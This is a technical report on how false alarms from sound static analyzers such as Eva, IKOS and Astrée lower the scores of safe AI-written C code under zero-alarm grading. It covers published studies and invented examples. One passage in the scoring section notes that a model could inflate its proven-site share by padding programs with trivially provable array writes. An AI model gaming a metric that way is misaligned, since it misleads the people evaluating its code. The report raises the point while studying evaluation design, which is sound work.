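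The slides give an average warning rate of 1.31%, which is the mean of the 13 applications' percentages. Dividing all the warnings by all the checks gives 1.26%. The rate varied widely between applications: `sensio` had 79 of the 172 warnings and a rate of 9.6%, while the median rate was 0.5%. Only the two smallest applications, with about 445 checks each, had no warnings. A grader using the zero-alarm rule would therefore fail 11 of the 13 applications, even though IKOS proved more than 98% of all the checks.

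Some of the warnings may be correct. NASA found about 17 real bugs, but it is unclear from the slides whether the table dates from before or after the fixes. Even if each bug accounted for one of the 172 warnings, about 155 would be left. The slides give no version number for IKOS. Their comparison of tools describes the false positive rates of IKOS and Frama-C as similar and has question marks in place of rates for Astrée and for Polyspace, a commercial analyzer.

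NASA lists three common sources of false positives: unknown library functions, "bad" code patterns, and imprecision of the analysis. A stub helps with library functions. The code patterns are all legal C, and the slides give three examples:

- A function carries one success flag through a series of `if` statements, each of which runs the next step only if the flag is still true. When the branches meet, the analyzer knows only that the flag is true or false, and it can lose track of which steps have succeeded.
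- A program keeps all its data in one large global structure, which makes it harder to check for buffer overflows. NASA recommends separate variables.
- A loop counter has a small type, such as a 16-bit integer. C converts the counter to a wider type for each comparison and addition, and the translation that IKOS analyzes stores the results in temporary variables. A bound that the analyzer learns for a temporary variable may not carry over to the counter.

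NASA's example of imprecision is an initialization function that returns early with an error code whenever a step fails. The analyzer merges the successful and failed paths, so it can lose the fact that a success code means everything was set up. The slides also recommend early returns to fix the success-flag pattern. Early returns keep the paths separate inside the function, but the analyzer can still merge them on returning to the caller. The temporary workaround is to end the program on each failure branch, which the slides call ugly.

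*Assessing Software Weakness Detection Capabilities*, a 2026 study by Hovhannisyan, Mirakyan and colleagues, also tested IKOS on Juliet, the collection of test programs that NIST used for Astrée and Eva. It measured average F1 scores of 95.46% for double free, where a program releases the same memory twice, and 89.67% for use after free, where it uses memory it has released. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are real bugs, and recall, the share of real bugs that the tool finds, so it mixes false alarms with missed bugs. Treated as a single score, an F1 of 89.67% could mean a precision of 81% with no missed bugs, or 19% of bugs missed with no false alarms.

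The study attributes some missed bugs to wide characters and to widening in loops. The second cause is surprising because widening enlarges the set of values the analyzer considers possible, which should cause extra alarms, not missed bugs. The study may have counted only certain kinds of IKOS report as detections, which could explain the result. Either way, its scores cannot be used as a false-alarm rate.

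### NIST's test looked for missed bugs

NIST evaluated Astrée and Frama-C in SATE VI Ockham. According to NIST, the US National Security Agency developed the Juliet test suite and first released it in 2010, and version 1.3 followed in October 2017. Each Juliet test case has a "bad" function with a deliberate bug and one or more "good" functions that contain the same code with the bug fixed.

The three criteria were that the tool's makers claimed it was sound, that it produced findings for at least 75% of the appropriate sites in at least one weakness class and one test case, and that none of its findings were incorrect.

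Black and Walia explain the check for incorrect findings with sets. For one class of weakness, let U be all the sites, B the buggy sites, and W the sites where the tool warns. For a sound tool, the absence of a warning at a site counts as a finding that the site is safe, so the tool's findings are F = U − W. In the previous round, SATE V, NIST tested Frama-C alone. It used a purpose-written program to work out U for each class, then checked that F ∩ B was empty, meaning the tool had cleared no buggy site. For SATE VI, NIST decided that working out U was not worth the effort and checked whether B ⊆ W instead. The two tests are equivalent, because a buggy site without a warning would be in F.

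False alarms are the sites in W but not in B, and neither test counts them. A tool that warned at every site would have W = U and no findings, and it would pass both tests. The 75% criterion exists to exclude such a tool, but Black and Walia acknowledge that they could not calculate whether the tools met it without the size of U. They believe both tools would satisfy it because both produced thousands of warnings. This is weak support, since a warning about a possible error does not settle whether the code at that site is correct.

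AbsInt, which sells Astrée, interprets the result more favourably in *Astrée satisfies NIST’s sound-analysis criteria*, which says that a tool must find all defects and "the rate of false alarms must be low" to satisfy the criteria. This fairly describes the purpose of the 75% criterion, but NIST did not measure that criterion. Even if it had, a tool could have passed with a quarter of the sites undecided in any one class, and more in the others.

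NIST established that Astrée warned at all 18,954 buggy sites it considered. The evaluators processed 36,316 alarms in total, but the difference of 17,362 is not a count of false alarms. In one class, all 1,450 unmatched alarms were correct because an earlier overflow had damaged a string and a later function read past the end of the string. NIST left these out of its list of bugs because they were consequences of errors already on it. In another class, 4,412 of 4,792 unmatched alarms involved a single macro that produces random numbers. Some alarms pointed to real conversions that lose information but were unrelated to the bug under test.

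Astrée's results also depended on its set-up. At first, it missed 54 reads past the end of a string because its model of `printf` did nothing. Astrée reported them once the evaluators replaced this with a model that reads the string up to its final zero. Telling Astrée to follow more loop iterations individually cut the number of unmatched alarms about uninitialized data to about a quarter. The evaluators spent three or four full days, with help from the tool makers, getting the tools to report the errors they were interested in.

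The tools exposed thousands of mistakes in Juliet's answer key. The key omitted 576 integer overflows in one group of tests and listed 26 truncation errors in code that had none. For some double frees, it gave the line of the first, harmless release instead of the second. Some of the "good" functions were also wrong, including 38 that applied `abs`, which takes an `int`, to a `long`. Frama-C stopped its analysis there. Anyone who had counted every alarm on a "good" function as false would have misclassified correct alarms.

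### Frama-C's own count on Juliet

Frama-C's developers did publish a count of false alarms. Maroneze (2018), in *Frama-C/Eva in SATE VI with Juliet 1.3*, ran Eva from Frama-C 18 on the good and bad versions of the test cases in 29 categories that Eva handles. The result for each program was one of the following:

| Result | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| Correct (a bad program with an alarm, or a good one without) | 44,668 |
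| Good program with a false alarm | 751 |
| Bad program without an alarm | 0 |
| Program that did not terminate | 3 |

Maroneze reports a precision of 98.3%, defined as the share of correct results among all results, excluding three programs that did not terminate. That total includes the buggy programs, all of which Eva flagged. If safe and buggy programs are equally numerous, as the pairing suggests, Eva raised false alarms on 3.3% of about 22,700 safe programs. Precision in the usual sense, the share of flagged programs that are buggy, would be about 97%. The 3.3% is the relevant figure for a grade that requires zero alarms.

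NIST tested the same version of Frama-C on an overlapping set of Juliet cases and processed 42,056 warnings for 18,826 buggy sites. This is consistent with Maroneze's 751 because NIST counted individual warnings and combined the output of four runs with different options, so a warning from the least precise run stayed in the total even if the other runs had cleared it. Black and Walia attribute most or all of the superfluous warnings about division by zero to combining the runs.

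Many of these warnings were about divisions guarded by a test for zero, like the one in the first section. Maroneze removed 308 false alarms by switching on an extra domain that records the sign of a value, including whether it can be zero. He also turned off warnings that do not indicate runtime errors and corrected some of the test programs.

The remaining false alarms came from a few causes, which recur because Juliet reuses the same patterns in many programs. One was Frama-C's description of `snprintf`, a standard function that writes formatted text into a buffer. The description did not guarantee that the text ends with a zero character, so when a program later used the text, Eva had to allow for a read past the end of the buffer. In a group of division tests, the descriptions of network functions were also too vague. Frama-C's developers may have improved these descriptions since 2018.

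### Short and varied programs

Every low rate above required preparation, but only some of it would carry over to grading AI-written code. A grader can reuse general improvements, such as a model of `snprintf` or a domain for signs, on any program. Adapting the tool to each program would be impractical, and the 2,302 directives in the cockpit software are that kind of work, since they apply to particular places in one code base. The BioSentinel and Juliet figures are therefore better guides for a grader than the results on flight control software, though they too depend on models or options that somebody chose with the code in mind.

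Short programs have fewer places for a false alarm, but even those of a few hundred lines often trigger alarms. Astrée's developers tried the tool on four programs for Lego Mindstorms robots. It raised no alarms on the 162-line program, but failed to prove 3%, 2% and 5% of the lines in the programs with 302, 439 and 4,500 lines, respectively. At least some of the alarms on the largest program were reasonable, because that program lets floating-point calculations overflow and repairs the results afterwards.

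Juliet's programs are also short, but they are much less varied than their number suggests. If one library description caused many of the 751 failures, a small correction to it could change the rate noticeably. The 3.3% is therefore a poor guide to the rate for thousands of unrelated solutions, each with its own loops and data structures. AI-written solutions to ordinary tasks also use many features that the flight control programs avoided, such as dynamic memory, strings and pointer arithmetic. These features caused many of the alarms on the maintenance application.

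An analyzer with good general settings would probably raise false alarms at between one and several percent of the sites in AI-written code, and on more than 3.3% of the safe programs. This estimate is extrapolated from results on software that people or code generators wrote, under conditions that mostly favoured the tools.

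## Which studies have checked AI-written C code this way, and what did they count?

None of the closest studies, from 2025 and 2026, counted a sound analyzer's alarms on AI-written C, which would be better than an estimate extrapolated from flight software. Researchers at Maynooth University in Ireland ran Eva on hundreds of C files, but people had written nearly all of them. Other groups checked C written by models, but they used proof tools or analyzers that can miss errors. The failures they counted ranged from missing proofs to compile errors and memory leaks.

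### Eva on 355 files from CASP

*Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) compares five ways of producing ACSL annotations for existing C code: three language models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct), RTE, and a Python script that matches patterns in the code. The researchers ran Eva on the plain C files before generating any annotations, so the Eva results describe the existing code and not the models' output.

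The files come from CASP, a dataset that pairs C functions with ACSL specifications. Hertzberg, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2025) built it from two versions of The Stack, a large collection of public source code. Of about 25.7 million C files, 2,958 contained ACSL, and 1,180 of those needed only the standard C libraries. Frama-C's WP and RTE plug-ins verified 292 of the 1,180 unchanged. They sent the other 888 to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, along with the conditions that Frama-C could not prove, and allowed up to seven attempts per file. Gemini repaired 177, bringing the total to 469 verified files.

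Gemini's prompt included an instruction not to alter the C code "unless absolutely necessary", so most of its changes should be in the annotations. Many different programmers wrote the code, apart from any C that Gemini changed in those 177 files.

Beg and colleagues describe the dataset as 506 C programs, but 506 is the number of function-specification pairs that Hertzberg and colleagues extracted from their 469 files. Beg and colleagues set aside 151 files as empty or incomplete and ran Eva on the remaining 355, with these results:

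| Group | Files | Mean statement coverage | Mean alarms per file | Most alarms in one file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All files | 355 | 81.41% | 0.12 | 3 |
| Analysis succeeded | 145 | 81.41% | 0.29 | 3 |
| Analysis failed | 210 | none | 0.00 | 0 |

Eva analyzed 145 of the 355 files (40.8%), and its average of 0.29 alarms per file implies 42 alarms in total. The 0.12 in the first row is those 42 alarms divided by all 355 files. It counts each of the 210 failed analyses as a program with no alarms, so it is too low to use as an alarm rate. The 81% coverage figure in the same row leaves out the failed files. Counting them as zeros would have cut it to 33%.

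The failed analyses matter even more for a zero-alarm grade. Beg and colleagues don't give the number of files without an alarm, but their figures limit it. No file had more than three alarms, so the 42 alarms were spread over at least 14 files. At least one file had three, so they were spread over at most 40. The pass rate then depends on what the grader does with the 210 failures:

| Treatment of the failed analyses | Share of files that pass |
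|---|---|
| Leave them out | 72% to 90% of 145 |
| Count them as fails | 30% to 37% of 355 |
| Count them as free of alarms | 89% to 96% of 355 |

Only the second row follows the zero-alarm rule. It gives a weak lower bound on the share of safe programs, because most of the files failed for reasons that may be unrelated to safety.

Beg and colleagues' description of the Eva run gives no reason for the failures and no Eva version or options. A missing `main` function probably explains many of the failures. Eva stops with an error if it can't find `main`, unless the user names another entry point, and Hertzberg and colleagues kept any self-contained file with ACSL in it, whether or not it had a `main`. In that case, the failures are not evidence about the code, and a harness for each file would have prevented most of them. The 145 successes would then be mostly files with their own `main`,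 which often passes fixed values to the functions it calls. Such files are easy to analyze, which may help explain the small number of alarms.

The description also mentions no check of the 42 alarms, although this dataset makes one unusually easy. Hertzberg and colleagues kept only files in which WP had proved every assertion that RTE generated. Those assertions cover the safety of array accesses, divisions and signed arithmetic, so an Eva alarm at one of these sites is false if the functions' contracts hold in the run that Eva analyzes.

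Two things complicate this. Eva checks for some errors that RTE leaves out by default, such as reading an uninitialized variable. Beg and colleagues also first cleaned the files to get "pure C", which would remove contracts. One of Hertzberg and colleagues' example functions swaps two integers through the pointers `x` and `y`, and its contract requires both pointers to be valid. If Eva starts at this function without the contract, it treats the pointers as possibly null and raises an alarm at the first use of `*x`. The function is correct under its contract, which the analyzed file doesn't include.

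Most of the 42 alarms are therefore probably false. If all were false, requiring zero alarms would wrongly fail between 10% and 28% of the 145 analyzed files, well above the 3.3% in Frama-C's own test on Juliet. But this rate is for human-written programs, many of them probably written with Frama-C in mind, since they already included ACSL annotations.

Beg and colleagues asked WP to prove the annotations that each model had written. Using the Alt-Ergo solver, WP proved on average 95% of the conditions for DeepSeek's annotations, 83% for OLMo's and 81% for GPT-5.2's. The C code came from the same collection each time, although the number of completed runs differed between models. The gaps therefore mostly reflect the annotations, and a grader should not take these percentages as a measure of code quality. The study's tables disagree about which results belong to RTE and which to the Python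 script, so the corresponding rates for those two are unusable.

The same group has run Eva on another set of C programs, which includes correct implementations and variants with obvious or subtle differences. *Formal Verification of a Curated Dataset through Frama-C tools* (Beg, 2026) charts the types of alarm for each category but gives no false-alarm rate.

### Proof and an industrial analyzer on generated code

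Two studies that share several authors checked model-written C code, but mainly by proof. Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg (2024) built VeCoGen, a tool that asks a language model for a program that meets an ACSL specification. The user also supplies a plain-language description and some test cases. WP checks each candidate, including the runtime-error conditions from RTE, and the model revises its code until a candidate passes or the tool gives up. According to Beg and colleagues, VeCoGen solved 13 of 15 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site.

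The specification covers both what the program computes and runtime errors, so a failure may mean a wrong result, a runtime error or just an unfinished proof.

In *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification*, Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models on three real safety-critical software modules from the car industry. They used four kinds of prompt, with or without a worked example and with or without an instruction to reason step by step. Each module got 800 attempts, or 20 for each combination of model and prompt if they were divided evenly. The models succeeded 540 times on the first module (68%), 59 times on the second (7%) and 46 times on the third (6%).

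These success rates come from functional verification, a proof that the code does what its specification requires. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues used the static analyzer, together with human evaluation, to check non-functional requirements, which are rules about how the code must be written. In their abstract, they identify the tool only as "an industrial static analyzer". The generated programs frequently met these requirements. When they fell short, they typically broke a rule about reading and writing variables once, or declared a variable with a wider scope than it needed.

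A rule of the first kind usually requires a function to copy each shared input into a local variable once, work on the copy, and write each output once. Suppose a function reads the vehicle's speed from shared memory, compares it with a limit, and then reads it again to calculate a braking force. If another task changes the speed between the two reads, the function uses two different speeds. The second read breaks the rule, but the code need not contain a runtime error. Such a finding reports a broken rule rather than a possible runtime error, so the study gives no false-alarm rate for runtime-error grading, whichever analyzer it used.

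### Clang's analyzer on 212 commits

*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on changes to existing software. It used 212 small commits that developers had made to eight open-source C projects, including FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, and wolfSSL, an encryption library. Of the commits, 187 fixed bugs and 25 added features. GPT-4o, Ministral3-14B and Qwen3-Coder-30B each tried every change once, given the affected file and the original commit message, except that Qwen could not attempt 14 wolfSSL commits with very large files.

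Chong and colleagues put each patch into the project and ran the Clang static analyzer, part of the Clang compiler project, with its default and experimental checkers. They did the same for the developers' own patches, which gives a useful baseline. They counted issues rather than deciding whether each patch passed or failed. The following table regroups their categories:

| Issues | Developers | GPT-4o | Ministral3 | Qwen3-Coder |
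|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null pointer dereference | 23 | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| Unsafe cast | 34 | 64 | 72 | 9 |
| Double free or use after free | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Uninitialized variable | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Undeclared name, syntax or type error | 0 | 71 | 95 | 21 |
| Empty or partial patch | 0 | 0 | 7 | 44 |

Chong and colleagues report 159 issues for GPT-4o and 61 for the developers, a difference of 160%. But 71 of GPT-4o's issues are errors that stop the code from compiling, and a grader doesn't need an analyzer to find those. Without them, GPT-4o has 88 issues, 44% more than the developers. Unsafe casts account for the entire remaining difference. The developers' code had more null pointer warnings than any model's. (The categories for Ministral3 and Qwen add up to 191 and 86, slightly less than the published totals of 195 and 97.)

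Qwen's result has the same problem as the failed Eva analyses. Chong and colleagues count 53 issues for Qwen, 13% fewer than for the developers, after leaving out empty and partial patches. But 44 of Qwen's patches were empty or incomplete, and as they acknowledge, an analyzer finds fewer issues when there is less code to check.

Nobody appears to have checked the warnings one by one. Two PhD students independently judged whether each patch did its job, but a patch can do its job and still deserve a warning, or fail and have only false warnings. The 61 issues reported in the developers' patches suggest that false alarms were common, because the projects had accepted these patches and they passed every available test. This doesn't prove that the code is safe, but if the analyzer were nearly always right, FFmpeg's developers would have left about 56 real defects in a sample of 75 small commits.

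Clang's analyzer follows individual paths through the code, so a typical false alarm involves a path that no execution can take, whereas a typical false alarm from Eva involves a value that no execution can produce. Clang's analyzer does not cover every path, so a patch without warnings lacks the guarantee that comes with a clean Eva run.

### Infer and ESBMC on small generated programs

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026), in *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, checked every alarm. They adapted 100 beginner-level tasks from a Python benchmark to C and gave them to four open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. After some automatic cleaning, the code from all four models compiled for 89 tasks, giving 356 files.

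Dolcetti and colleagues used Infer, an open-source analyzer from Meta. They enabled its checkers for buffer overruns and memory safety, as well as its syntax-based checks, and counted reports of selected issue types. They chose these types partly because they were less likely to produce false positives. The list includes null pointers, buffer overruns, integer overflows and memory leaks, though memory leaks are not runtime errors in the sense used here because they only waste memory.

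Infer reported nothing in 328 of the 356 files (92%) and raised 44 reports on the other 28. Every author reviewed the reports independently, and they found five to be false: three buffer overruns, one uninitialized value and one memory leak. They call the resulting 11.4% a false positive rate, but it is the share of reports that are false. If Infer missed no real errors, it wrongly flagged at most five of 333 safe files, or 1.5%.

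Even five false reports could change the ranking of the models. Dolcetti and colleagues counted any file with a false report as unsafe when they calculated their published shares of safe files, which range from 87% to 96%. Gemma comes first with 85 safe files out of 89, and Llama 3 8B has 84. All of Gemma's reports were real, but three of Llama's were false. If each of those three was the only report in its file, Llama would have 87 safe files and overtake Gemma. Dolcetti and colleagues also passed the false reports back to the models for repair, partly because an automatic pipeline would have nobody to filter them out.

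Infer looks for likely bugs and does not try to prove their absence, so its false alarms are wrong reports of likely bugs. Eva raises a false alarm when it cannot prove that safe code is safe. The difference is smaller for buffer overruns, because Infer's checker for them uses intervals and could also flag the copy loop.

ESBMC, a bounded model checker, searches for an execution that fails within a fixed number of steps. *CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025) lists a dataset called FormAI-v2, which contains 331,000 AI-written C files labelled by ESBMC. ESBMC marked 62% of them as vulnerable, while Infer flagged 8% of the files in Dolcetti and colleagues' study. The programs and AI models also differ, so the gap does not measure how many more errors ESBMC finds.

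Dubniczky and colleagues' own benchmark grades tools instead of generated code. It has 250 small C programs handwritten by security experts. Of these, 150 contain one known vulnerability and 100 contain none, so every report on those 100 is false. ESBMC raised few false positives on this benchmark, while conventional static analyzers raised many. ESBMC's false alarms typically arise because it allows an input or a library result that cannot occur in practice. It does not merge values from different branches into one range, so it would not raise the false alarm at the division guarded by `x != 0`.

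## How much does a false-alarm rate lower the score of correct code?

If 1% of the sites in safe code draw a false alarm, a grader that requires zero alarms can fail about 40% of safe programs with 50 sites and 87% of those with 200. The actual loss depends on whether the alarms fall in a few programs or in many. The loss also differs between AI models, because they write programs of different lengths and styles, so the scores can rank two models in the wrong order.

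### Small rates over many sites

Suppose a safe program has n sites, each with an independent chance p of a false alarm. The program passes a zero-alarm grade with probability (1 − p)^n. The randomness comes from which program the model writes, because an analyzer with fixed settings gives the same alarms every time it runs on the same code.

| Sites in the program | Passes if p = 0.1% | Passes if p = 1% | Passes if p = 5% |
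|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 50 | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 82% | 13% | under 0.01% |

The earlier temperature program has 20 sites in 17 lines, so 200 sites correspond to about 170 lines of similar code. At p = 1%, every 69 additional sites halve the pass rate. For 95% of safe 200-site programs to pass, p would have to be about 0.026%, or one false alarm in 3,900 sites. Astrée had a lower rate on flight control software, but only after specialists had refined it for that program.

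General-purpose analyzers are closer to the last column, since they typically leave at least 5% of checks unresolved. Blanchet and colleagues consider this acceptable for a compiler that removes unnecessary run-time checks, because the compiler keeps any check it cannot resolve. Under a zero-alarm grade, a single unresolved check fails the whole program.

### Alarms come in groups

The formula assumes that alarms are independent, but one lost bound can set off several. GNU Chess, an open-source chess program, has a function that reads one array at positions `f` and `t` and another at `(f + t) / 2`. Both arrays have 64 elements. An analyzer that has lost the bounds on `f` and `t` raises three alarms. If the first two accesses are safe, the third must be too, because the average of two valid positions is valid.

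*Sound Non-Statistical Clustering of Static Analysis Alarms* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) automated this reasoning. Its method looks for a small set of "dominant" alarms. If all the dominant alarms in a group are false, the rest of the group must be false too. To find them, the method assumes that an alarm is false, removes the failing values at that point, and checks which other alarms disappear.

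They tested the method on 14 C programs with Sparrow, a buffer-overflow analyzer that uses intervals. It reduced 5,518 alarms to 3,057 dominant ones, a cut of 45%. The reduction varied widely between programs, as these four show:

| Program | Alarms | Dominant alarms | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| `archimedes` | 119 | 24 | 80% |
| `gnuchess` | 1,040 | 329 | 68% |
| `129.compress` | 66 | 35 | 47% |
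| `grep` | 948 | 811 | 14% |

`archimedes` has almost twice as many alarms as `129.compress` but fewer dominant ones, so the two counts rank the programs in opposite orders.

Even dominant alarms can overstate the number of separate problems, because the method only merges alarms when one settles another. Muske, Talluri and Serebrenik (2018), in *Repositioning of Static Analysis Alarms*, give the example of a program that divides by `n` in both branches of an `if` statement. Neither alarm settles the other, since no single pass through the code executes both divisions. One check that `n` is nonzero, placed after the branches, can replace both alarms. In a test that began with 33,162 alarms from 20 applications, merging alarms this way removed up to 20% of those left after ordinary grouping, with a median of 7.25%.

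A grader without such tools could use the cruder rule of counting at most one alarm per variable in each function. *SWIRL* (2025), a paper on summarizing warnings, cites evidence that reports about the same function or variable in the same file are likely duplicates.

The pass rate can change greatly when false alarms occur in groups. Suppose safe programs each have 200 sites, with p = 1%. If alarms are independent, 13% of the programs pass. Now suppose the sites form 40 groups of five, and each group has a 1% chance of alarms at all five sites and otherwise has none. The pass rate is then 0.99^40, or 67%. Programs average two alarms each in both cases, but with grouping, the third that fail average about six.

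Differences between programs also raise the pass rate above the formula's prediction. IKOS gave warnings on 1.26% of its checks across the BioSentinel software. At that rate, the formula gives an application with 445 checks a 0.4% chance of having no warnings, but both applications of about that size had none.

Beg and colleagues' Eva run is less informative about whether alarms group in the same files. If the 42 alarms had fallen at random on the 145 analyzed files, about 75% of the files would have had none. The true share is between 72% and 90%, so the alarms could have been random or grouped.

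A grader therefore can't use the per-site rate alone to work out how many safe programs fail. The formula will usually overstate that number, by an amount that depends on the code.

### Two models in the wrong order

Let s be the share of a model's programs that are safe, and f the share of those safe programs that draw at least one false alarm. If the analyzer is sound and every analysis finishes, no unsafe program passes. The measured pass rate q is then the share of programs that are safe and draw no alarm:

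q = s(1 − f)

This is a special case of a formula for any imperfect grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the general formula to language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. These judges make mistakes in both directions. In one of the paper's examples, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so it overestimates any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates any model above that. A sound analyzer never accepts an unsafe program, so it can only underestimate a model's true score.

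The following numbers are invented. Two models each write 400 programs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe programs | 320 (s = 80%) | 260 (s = 65%) |
| Safe programs with a false alarm | 128 (f = 40%) | 39 (f = 15%) |
| Programs that pass | 192 (q = 48%) | 221 (q = 55%) |

Model A's share of safe programs is 15 percentage points higher, but its score is 7 points lower, at 48% versus 55%. Both scores are valid lower bounds on the share of safe programs, but comparing two lower bounds doesn't show which share is larger.

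If f were the same for both models, the scores would rank them correctly. At f = 40%, the scores would be 48% and 39%. The gap would shrink, but the ratio between the scores would stay the same as the ratio between the true shares. If f is 15% for model B, model A scores lower than model B once its own f exceeds 31%. Similarly, a new version of a model could score lower than the old one if it wrote safe code more often but also wrote longer programs.

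### Why the rate differs between models

Program length alone could produce the gap in the example. If p = 1% at every site and alarms are independent, f is about 40% for programs with 50 sites and 15% for programs with 16. Model A would then score lower only because its programs were three times as long, even though the analyzer was equally accurate at every site in both models' code.

Pointers and arrays raise the false-alarm rate because the analyzer often doesn't know which piece of memory a write changes. Blanchet and colleagues describe a program that sets both elements of an array to 0, then sets them to 1 one at a time. To save memory, an analyzer may keep one interval for the whole array. When the program writes 1 to one element, the other may still be 0, so the interval becomes [0, 1] and stays there after both writes. If the program later divides by an element of the array, the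 analyzer raises a false alarm. The same problem occurs when a pointer might refer to either of two variables, because a write through the pointer leaves one of them unchanged.

Memory that a program allocates while it runs is harder still, because the analyzer must also work out its size. Lee and colleagues found that almost all buffers were allocated this way in `grep` and `sbm`, the two programs where interval clustering worked worst. For most of these buffers, the analyzer could determine only that the size was zero or more. An analyzer that uses intervals can't prove any access to such a buffer safe, because the size could be zero.

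Muske and colleagues show two C functions, totaling about 40 lines, that draw six alarms because the analyzer treats the results of library functions as unknown. One function uses such a result as an index into an array of five elements. If the library function only returns values from 0 to 4, the access is safe and the alarm is false. A stub for the library function would remove the alarm, so f depends partly on whether the grader has stubs for the functions that a model tends to use.

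Blanchet and colleagues describe how floating-point rounding, both in the program and in the analyzer's own calculations, disturbs the analysis of loops. The analyzer accepts an interval for a loop once another pass through the body produces nothing outside it. Suppose the interval is [0, 100] and another pass would give exactly [0, 100]. To stay sound, the analyzer rounds the upper bound up to slightly more than 100, so the interval fails the test and the analysis continues. The extra passes take time and lose precision. Blanchet and colleagues fixed this by making the intervals slightly larger than necessary during the search, by a margin that suited their programs. Floating-point code also has more sites under Eva's default settings.

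Careful code can draw false alarms too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) presents EVIDENT, a system in which a language model prepares harnesses so that Eva can re-check warnings from another analyzer. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT could not dismiss 58 of 160 known false alarms. In some of those cases, the code contained the relevant safety check, but Eva could not use it to rule out the error.

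The invented rates of 40% and 15% are not extreme, since IKOS issued warnings on anywhere from 0% to 9.6% of checks across the applications of a single satellite.

### The same programs under other scoring rules

The two other scoring rules, the proven-site share and alarms per thousand lines, also work on the same invented models. Suppose model A's programs each have 50 sites and 60 lines, model B's each have 16 sites and 16 lines, and the analyzer reaches every site. Counting both safe and unsafe programs, 208 of A's programs and 179 of B's have alarms. The table shows the scores in two cases. In the first, each of these programs has one alarm. In the second, B's still have one each, but A's have three each because one lost bound affects several sites.

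| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe programs | 80% | 65% |
| Zero-alarm grade | 48% | 55% |
| Proven-site share, one alarm each | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Alarms per thousand lines, one alarm each | 9 | 28 |
| Proven-site share, three each for A | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| Alarms per thousand lines, three each for A | 26 | 28 |

The proven-site share removes the penalty for length. If each site has a chance p of a false alarm, a safe program's expected share is 1 − p, regardless of its length or whether the alarms come in groups. With one alarm each, the share correctly puts model A ahead.

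The share would also put model A ahead if A were the less safe model. Suppose A's programs were safe 65% of the time and B's 80%, with everything else unchanged. A would have 244 programs with alarms and a share of 98.8%, while B would have 128 and a share of 98.0%. The share favors long programs because each error affects a smaller fraction of their sites. A fatal error lowers the share by 2 points in a program with 50 sites and by about 6 in a program with 16.

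A model can also raise its share without writing safer code. Suppose each of model B's programs also wrote to 34 array elements at constant positions, such as `pad[0] = 0`. Each write is a site that any of these analyzers would easily prove safe. Model B's programs would then have 50 sites each, and its share would rise from 97.2% to 99.1%, just above model A's 99.0%. It would still write safe programs 65% of the time. The padding would not affect the zero-alarm grade because it draws no alarms.

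The number of alarms per thousand lines corrects for length in a similar way and has the same weakness. If the 34 writes took a line each, model B's figure would fall from 28 to 9. The figure also depends on the size of the alarm groups. Model A's triples when each of its flagged programs has three alarms instead of one, although the number of safe programs hasn't changed.

Counting only dominant alarms would remove some of the effect of grouping, but it would favour code with fixed-size buffers. Lee and colleagues' interval method removed 80% of the alarms in `archimedes`, where almost all buffers had fixed sizes, and 14% in `grep`, where almost none did. A model that writes code with fixed-size arrays would therefore have a larger share of its alarms removed than one whose code allocates memory at run time, even if both sets of alarms were equally redundant.

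A grader could instead tolerate one alarm per program. In the version of the example where each program has one alarm, all 400 programs from each model would pass, including 80 unsafe ones from A and 140 from B, so the pass rate would no longer be a lower bound on the share of safe programs.

### Why more test programs do not help

Testing more programs reduces the random error in q, which comes from the particular programs that a model happened to write. It does not bring q closer to s, because false alarms remove the same share of safe programs however many there are. For the two invented models, a larger test makes the wrong conclusion look more certain:

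| Programs per model | Model B's expected lead in the zero-alarm grade | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 points | −7 to 21 |
| 1,000 | 7 points | 3 to 12 |
| 10,000 | 7 points | 6 to 9 |

Model B is in fact 15 points behind, which is outside all three intervals. The grade still ranks B first about 85% of the time with 100 programs per model, and almost always with 1,000.

Something similar has happened with language models as graders. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but it appeared to be 12.7 points less accurate when Mistral Large was the judge (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3 points). A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also got the order wrong. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong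 ones when the answers came from Qwen.

These judges also accepted wrong answers, which a sound analyzer does not do, so the size of the error does not carry over to alarm-based grading. The cause does carry over, because in both cases the grader's error rate depends on whose work it grades. Lee and colleagues show that with an extremely large test set, the remaining uncertainty in a corrected score comes entirely from the sample used to measure the judge's errors. Measuring an analyzer's errors requires checking by other means which of a model's flagged programs are safe.

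## How do precision settings change the score?

The false-alarm rate depends on the analyzer's settings as well as on the code, so a grader can lower it without changing the programs. Bühler and colleagues divide Eva's options into two kinds. Correctness options state assumptions, such as the target machine, and a wrong one can make the results wrong. Tuning options trade time and memory for precision, and cannot make the results wrong. Better tuning can therefore replace a false alarm with a proof, but it cannot remove the alarm at a site where an execution really fails. Tuning changes f but not s in the formula q = s(1 − f), so the pass rate q is a lower bound on the share of safe programs s at every tuning setting.

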